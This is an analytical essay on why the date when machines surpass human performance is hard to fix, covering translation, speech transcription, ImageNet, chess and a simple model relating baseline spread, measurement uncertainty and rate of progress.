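With all these tests, researchers can choose the human baseline after they know roughly how good the machines are, but a forecast has to name it in advance. The 2017 survey *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* used a bilingual amateur as the baseline for translating most types of text in most popular languages, and a typical person for transcribing speech in a noisy place.

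This wording specifies in advance whom the machine has to match, but the survey didn't name a test, a margin or a judge for deciding when a machine had reached either level. Researchers also rarely test machines against these people, because they usually hire professionals instead.

For translation, the existing evidence is still enough to say provisionally that machines had reached the milestone by 2025, at least for many widely spoken languages. At WMT 2025, at least one machine was clearly ahead of the agency's human translation from English into five languages, including Chinese and Russian. A machine that beats a paid translator very probably beats a bilingual person with no experience of translating. The readers who preferred published translations of novels in 2026 don't count against this, because literary translators are far more skilled than the milestone requires. The description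 of the Last Translation Benchmark also mentions claims that machines have reached "layman human parity" in languages with plenty of data.

It is harder to say when they reached it. Microsoft's Chinese system outscored the original WMT reference in 2018, but Microsoft regarded that reference as non-professional work. A generous judge could accept this as the first success, though only for one language pair and one type of text. A stricter judge would wait for evidence from many languages and choose a date in the 2020s. The researchers' median forecast of eight years pointed to the mid-2020s, so it was either about right or several years too late, depending on the judge.

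The transcription milestone is in a worse position. Microsoft and IBM compared their systems with professionals on telephone calls rather than in noisy rooms. In July 2026, the leading systems still got 12 to 20% of words wrong in speech with background noise. Finding out whether a typical person would do better would require asking ordinary people to transcribe the same recordings.

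## Does the lack of a date mean that progress was slow?

Nobody can say in which year machines reached the 2017 survey's transcription milestone, but that doesn't show that they approached it slowly. How long machines take to cross the range of human performance doesn't determine how precisely the end of the crossing can be dated. Chess programs took about 49 years to cross that range, yet the end can be dated to within nine years, or to a single day if Deep Blue's match is accepted as the end. Image classifiers crossed much of the range in a few years, and people still disagree about whether they have reached the end of it.

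### A fast traversal with a disputed end

In the ImageNet contest, a program makes five guesses about what a photograph shows, choosing from 1,000 categories. It scores a point if any guess matches the label in the database. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) concludes that programs took three years, from 2012 to 2015, to improve from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

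Both human levels are based on very few people. Five people, including AI Impacts' own researchers, took the test without a time limit for the untrained level, and their median error rate was 19%. The trained level comes from the better of two annotators who had learned many of the categories. That annotator got 5.1% of 1,500 images wrong. The table includes other human levels that AI Impacts could have chosen. The program results for 2011, 2013 and 2017 come from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which calls a program superhuman once it makes half as many errors as people.

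| Human level | Error rate | Programs reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest of the five untrained people | 26% | 2011 |
| Median of the five | 19% | 2012 |
| Best of the five | 11% | 2013 or 2014 |
| Better of the two trained annotators | 5.1% | February 2015 |
| Half that annotator's error rate | About 2.5% | 2017 |

The two projects interpret the annotator's 5.1% differently. AI Impacts uses it as the benchmark for high human performance and labels the programs that passed it superhuman, while *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats it as average human performance.

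The annotator's score is also uncertain. It is based on about 77 mistakes, so chance alone gives a 90% interval of roughly 4.2% to 6.0%. The error rate of Microsoft's February 2015 system, 4.94%, was inside that interval, and that of its December 2015 system, 3.6%, was below it. Programs therefore overtook this one person within a narrow window, in 2015 or shortly before. But few people label ImageNet pictures as a hobby or a job, and AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how well a talented and fully trained person would do.

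Researchers have also found that about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. If that share holds for the test images, a program with an error rate of 3.6% must be matching some of the wrong labels, which is easier when it gets five guesses per image. Stanford University's AI Index for 2024 nevertheless reported that AI had surpassed the human baseline for image classification in 2015. Karlsson disputes this in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*.

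### How long should a dispute last?

A simple model, which doesn't come from any published study, relates the speed of progress to the length of the disputed period. Suppose raters score translations out of 100, and that the human translators one could reasonably choose as a baseline score between 80 and 82. Suppose also that the machine's measured score could be wrong by half a point in either direction. An enthusiast can claim that the machine has caught up once it measures 79.5, because its true score might be 80. A sceptic can hold out until it measures 82.5, because its true score might still be only 82. The disputed period lasts for as long as the machine takes to gain those three points:

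width of the disputed period = (spread of defensible baselines + measurement uncertainty) / yearly progress

With a spread of 2 points and an uncertainty of 1, the dispute over whether a machine has surpassed humans lasts three years if the machine gains 1 point a year and less than four months if it gains 10.

However, a machine that gains 10 points a year is also in dispute for three years if the defensible baselines are 29 points apart. A three-year dispute is therefore equally weak evidence of slow progress near the human level and of a wide spread of baselines. Inferring the speed of progress requires measuring the spread and the uncertainty first.

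In speech transcription, the dispute over whether machines had surpassed humans lasted ten months for the Switchboard calls and more than four years for the CallHome calls, although progress was about equally fast on both. While machines were passing the various human transcribers, they gained about 0.8 percentage points a year on Switchboard and 0.9 on CallHome. Nearly all of the difference in the length of the disputes comes from the spread of the human figures, which was 0.8 points on Switchboard and 4.5 on CallHome. Measured as a percentage of the remaining errors, progress was somewhat slower on CallHome, at about 10% a year compared with 14%, but this explains only a small part of a fivefold difference.

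In chess, the spread of baselines was close to zero because everyone agreed that Kasparov was the person to beat. But Deep Blue's strength relative to Kasparov was very uncertain. A rough 90% interval based on six games is about 370 Elo points wide. Chess programs gained about 43 points a year, so the model predicts a dispute of eight to nine years, and the actual range of defensible dates is nine years. The close agreement is partly luck, since other programs and other matches settled the question, but the case shows that a long dispute can come almost entirely from too few games.

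The model has another consequence if progress is steady. The time needed to cross the whole human range is the size of that range divided by yearly progress. Dividing the disputed period by the traversal cancels the speed:

disputed period / traversal = (spread + uncertainty) / human range

Doubling a machine's rate of improvement halves both the disputed period and the time taken to cross the human range, so the ratio between them stays the same. In chess, the uncertainty of 370 points was 18% of a human range of about 2,050 points, so roughly a fifth of the crossing would be in dispute at any speed. If the defensible baselines for a task cover half of the human range, as they might when one study hires amateurs and another hires experts, at least half of the crossing will be in dispute.

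Progress is rarely perfectly steady, and only its speed near the human level affects how long the disputed period lasts. A machine could take decades to reach the weakest human baseline and then pass all the others in a year.

### Steady gains that look like jumps

How researchers display progress, especially when they use pass-or-fail scores, can also make a crossing look more or less sudden than it was. Suppose a transcription program's word error rate halves every year, and the program is equally likely to get any word wrong. If the error rate is *e*, the chance of transcribing 50 words without a mistake is (1 − *e*)^50.

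| Year | Word error rate | Passages of 50 words without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 8% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 4% | 13% |
| 4 | 2% | 36% |
| 5 | 1% | 61% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 78% |

The error rate falls by the same proportion every year, but the last column stays near zero for two years and then rises from 1.5% to 61% in the next three. Steady improvement could be just as hard to see in an automation rate of 2.5%, like the one the Remote Labor Index reported at its launch.

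The leap can be real. A broadcaster that must send every faulty caption to an editor saves very little work in the second year and a great deal in the fifth. The abrupt column is more informative than the smooth one only if a nearly correct passage has no value to the user.

In this example, though, a person with an error rate of 4% would transcribe 13% of the passages perfectly, so the program matches the person in the third year by either measure. The two measures would give different dates only if people and machines distributed their mistakes differently. If the person makes most mistakes in a few noisy passages, the person will have more perfect passages than a program with the same error rate, and the program will catch up later on the pass-or-fail measure.

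Other metrics make progress seem to slow. The blogger srconstantin wrote that progress on ImageNet was levelling off, then added a correction. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so improvements in accuracy have to shrink as programs approach it. On a logarithmic scale, which shows proportional changes in the error rate, progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly steady apart from a jump in 2012.

From 2010 to 2012, the best error rate in the contest fell from 28.2% to 15.3%, a gain of 12.9 points in accuracy. From 2014 to the end of 2015, it fell from 6.7% to 3.6%, a gain of only 3.1 points. But each drop removed 46% of the errors, and the second took less time.

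Even the size of the 2012 jump depends on the scale used to measure it. AlexNet, that year's winner, was a neural network that began the wide use of deep learning for images. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* concludes that AlexNet did not represent more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, whether measured by the error rate, its logarithm or its inverse. A rough calculation from the winning scores of 2010 to 2012 gives about five years of progress for the error rate, between six and seven for the logarithm, and nine for the inverse.

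### Charts with one human line

A chart's designer creates a crossing date by drawing human performance as a single horizontal line. On a chart of the Switchboard results, the same machine curve would cross a line at 5.9% in October 2016 and a line at 5.1% in August 2017. A reader who sees only one of these lines can't tell from the chart that the other was available.

Freedom to Tinker (2018), a technology policy blog, shows how a human-level threshold can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump. In its model, the human error rate stays constant while the machine's falls exponentially. People do the task until the machine makes fewer errors than they do, and then the machine takes over. The value of the work is therefore flat until the switch, then rises sharply and levels off as the remaining errors disappear.

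Suppose people get 5% of decisions wrong and the machine's error rate halves every year. If a correct decision is worth a dollar and a wrong one is worth nothing, the average decision is worth 95 cents until the machine matches people. It is worth 97.5 cents a year later and 98.75 cents a year after that. Half of the possible improvement comes in the first year and three quarters in the first two, so on a chart covering several decades the rise looks like a single step.

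The model's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but two of them are unrealistic for transcription and translation. It assumes that all customers get work of the same human quality. If some hire people who get 10% of decisions wrong and others hire people who get 2.5% wrong, the first group will switch two years before the second, and the total value will rise gradually. The model also leaves out price. Some automatic transcription services charge less than 3% of what human services charge, so many customers will accept somewhat worse work long before the machine matches human quality. Freedom to Tinker mentions that people may also use more of a service as it improves, which would make the rise even more gradual.

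### A company that forecast the date

Translated, a translation company based in Rome, has timed translators to try to find when machine translation surpasses human translation. The company's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* (2022) defines *time to edit* as the total time a professional spends checking and correcting a machine-translated segment, divided by the number of words in the segment. The company averaged this over a large part of the work done on its editing software, where 136,000 freelancers had made more than 2 billion edits.

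This measure is useful because it comes from paid work instead of an experiment and puts all kinds of errors on one scale without anyone having to choose weights. But it reflects how long an error takes to fix, not how much harm the error does. A translator can correct "twice a week" to "twice a day" in a second or two, while an awkward but harmless paragraph may take a minute.

Translated calls the crossing the singularity and defines it as the point at which the best translators spend no longer editing a machine's translation than a colleague's, or about one second per word. According to The Next Web (2023), the average had fallen from around 3.5 seconds in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023, and the company expected it to reach one second in around five years. That forecast is consistent with the past decline of about 0.2 seconds a year and puts the crossing at about 2028. An earlier announcement,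 Translated's *The speed of progress towards singularity in AI*, had predicted the crossing in about six years.

Editing time falls by 0.2 seconds per word each year, so moving the human line by a tenth of a second moves the date by six months, and the exact definition of the line matters. The earlier announcement bases it on the time needed to correct a colleague's translation, while the 2022 account refers to a colleague's translation that needs no editing. These differ because professional work contains mistakes. By Translated's count, raw machine translation has about 50 errors per 1,000 words, and a translation reviewed by a top professional has about 10. If translators needed 1.5 seconds per word to check and correct a colleague's ordinary work, the same trend would have reached the human level in mid-2025.

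A more serious problem is that Translated left out all the sentences that translators didn't change, on the grounds that they contain no information about editing time. But a machine improves partly by producing more sentences that need no change. Suppose half of its sentences are perfect and take one second per word to check, while the other half take three seconds per word to edit. The true average is two seconds, but the average for edited sentences is three. If the share of perfect sentences then rises to 80%, the true average drops to 1.4 seconds, while the average for edited sentences stays at three.

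The one-second line, in contrast, is the time needed to check a translation that needs no changes. An average that excludes unedited sentences could reach that line only if correcting a sentence took no longer than reading a perfect one. The trend may still be a useful sign of progress, but extending it to the line compares sentences that needed edits with sentences that didn't.

Translated also removed sentences that took more than ten seconds per word, where translators had probably been interrupted or had unusual difficulty. It kept only six languages for which machines had plenty of data, and it excluded large customers' jobs, which were edited much faster than average. The date would therefore apply only to part of its business. The company says that changes in its software and in translators' standards had a negligible effect, because the time spent on perfect translations and the quality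 of finished work stayed stable.

Translated found that editing time fell in a nearly straight line, although it had expected a sudden drop whenever a major new kind of translation model came into use. The company attributes this to translators choosing for themselves when to switch, which spread the effect of each new model over time. Averaging over many users can therefore hide a jump. Pass-or-fail scores can have the opposite effect and make gradual progress look sudden.

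In November 2024, Translated's *Introducing Lara, a Breakthrough Translation AI System* (2024) said that a more powerful version of the company's new system, Lara, would reach the singularity in 2025, about three years ahead of the old trend. The announcement still defined the crossing by reviewing time. But the progress chart in Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities* showed errors per 1,000 words, with one line for the median professional in the company's network and another for the top 1%. The chart therefore implied at least two crossing dates, and Translated said Lara already made fewer errors than the median professional.

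In the same assessment, three professionals judged each of Lara's translations, and at least two considered it suitable for professional use in 65% of cases. The figure for the other machines was between 54% and 58%. The comparison included no human translations, so it is unclear whether professionals would have approved more or less than 65% of their colleagues' work.

Translated announced the third generation of Lara in July 2026. Its *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) reports that Lara 3 beat other machines in blind ratings, but gives no time to edit and doesn't claim that the crossing has happened. Its *Lara 3 Overview* (2026) also compares only machines, and says that at least two of three professionals had to approve a translation. It says that the leading systems have "broadly reached" the quality threshold buyers need, but not when. Translated's undated customer guide, *Localization Efficiency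 Metrics*, still mentions the one-second threshold but gives no current figure. The latest time to edit that the company has published seems to be the 2 seconds of January 2023.

The forecast of 2025 may still have been right, since Lara may have reached the human level on the company's original measure. But a forecast based on a single metric can be checked only if its author keeps publishing that metric, and a company that sells translation has an interest in announcing its successes in whichever form looks best.

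### Do machines cross the human range quickly?

The dispute about traversals began with general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued that people exaggerate the distance between an ordinary person and Albert Einstein because they rarely think about anything less intelligent than a human. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander explains that, on this view, an AI that took ten years to get from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee might still go from an average person to Einstein in a day.

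The philosopher Nick Bostrom is also associated with this picture. The forum post *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* calls it the Yudkowsky-Bostrom chart and objects that in many tasks the median practitioner is much closer to a beginner than to the best in the world.

The main argument for a narrow human range is that human brains are nearly identical compared with the brains of other animals, so turning an average mind into an exceptional one might take little additional engineering. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* replies that similar designs can perform very differently. Harmful mutations arise in every generation, and their effect can be like removing a random part from a machine, which can make it work much worse even if the machine was hard to build. The fastest runners cover a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones, although their bodies have much the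 same design.

This reply weakens Yudkowsky's argument but doesn't establish the opposite. As AI Impacts says, people would differ greatly in ability whether or not intelligence was hard to improve, so we can't infer much from those differences about how quickly machines will move through the human range.

AI Impacts' more direct evidence is the history of five tasks: chess, Go, draughts, handling physical objects and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. It concludes that machines usually took decades to go from low to high human performance. However, only the three board games cover nearly all of that range. Robots were still clumsy at handling objects. The *Jeopardy!* record covers only the two or three years in which programs went from the level of weaker champions to beyond the best one, and the estimate of at least a decade for the whole range is a guess based on other games. AI Impacts acknowledges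 that most of its examples are board games and that the pattern may be less common elsewhere. Games still dominate the later list of crossing times on its index page.

The sample contains so many games that it probably makes traversals look longer than they would be for other work. Researchers started on board games in the 1950s, when computers were very slow, so those traversals include decades of waiting for better hardware. Ambitious players also practise for years, which raises the top of the human range and lengthens traversals such as the one for chess. The ImageNet annotators practised on only a few hundred pictures, so the three-year figure may be too short. If thousands of people had trained for ImageNet tournaments since childhood, programs might have needed much longer to pass the best of them.

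Slow progress through the human range also occurs outside games. Alexander wrote in 2017 that self-driving cars seemed to have been stuck for a while between the worst and the best human drivers. In Go, whether progress looks slow or fast depends on the starting point. AI Impacts starts at beginner level and counts more than 30 years, while Alexander had once been impressed that programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating Lee Sedol within six months.

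The evidence from these skills favours a slow crossing, at least for tasks that people practise seriously. Yudkowsky has since said he was wrong about how long machines would take to get from the apparent level of a "village idiot" to that of Einstein. But all the completed cases are narrow systems that human engineers improved step by step, so they are weaker evidence about a general system that could improve itself.

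The speed of progress also affects how much the missing date matters. If a machine crosses the entire human range in a few months, choosing an amateur rather than an expert baseline changes the date when it surpasses humans by a few months at most, but if the crossing takes decades, the same choice can change the date by many years.

### A hidden moment or no moment at all

Some of the missing dates may exist, but nobody measured performance well enough to find them. In this view, a chess program first became stronger than Kasparov on a particular day, even though six games were too few to identify it.

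Alexander's essay suggests a different explanation. A self-driving car may react much faster than any person and still handle ice or a stray animal far worse. A system that seems to stay within the human range for a long time may have some abilities far above that range and others far below it, which average out. Each ability could surpass the human level on a clear date, but the overall date would depend on how the abilities are weighted, as it does with accuracy and fluency in translation.

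Alexander considers this partly right but finds it surprising that such averages so often fall within the human range. One of his readers replied that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance of winning. Nobody organises a contest in compiling spreadsheets, for example. If so, researchers mostly argue about parity on tasks where machines happen to have a mix of strengths and weaknesses, and these tasks are the least likely to have a single moment when machines surpass humans.

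The width model gives a rough way to separate the two explanations. Better measurement can reduce the uncertainty almost to zero, but it can't reduce the spread between defensible baselines. In chess, uncertainty caused almost all of the dispute, so better measurement would have revealed the date. On Switchboard, the uncertainty was about 0.8 percentage points and the spread was also 0.8, so perfect measurement would have removed half of the disputed period. On CallHome, the uncertainty was about 1.1 points and the spread was 4.5, so it would have removed only a fifth.

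Nobody has measured these quantities on a common scale for translation. But when two groups of raters compared the Czech system's translations with human ones, the professionals clearly preferred the human versions, while the non-professionals had no significant preference. More ratings from both groups would give a more precise estimate of the difference between them, but most of that difference would probably remain.
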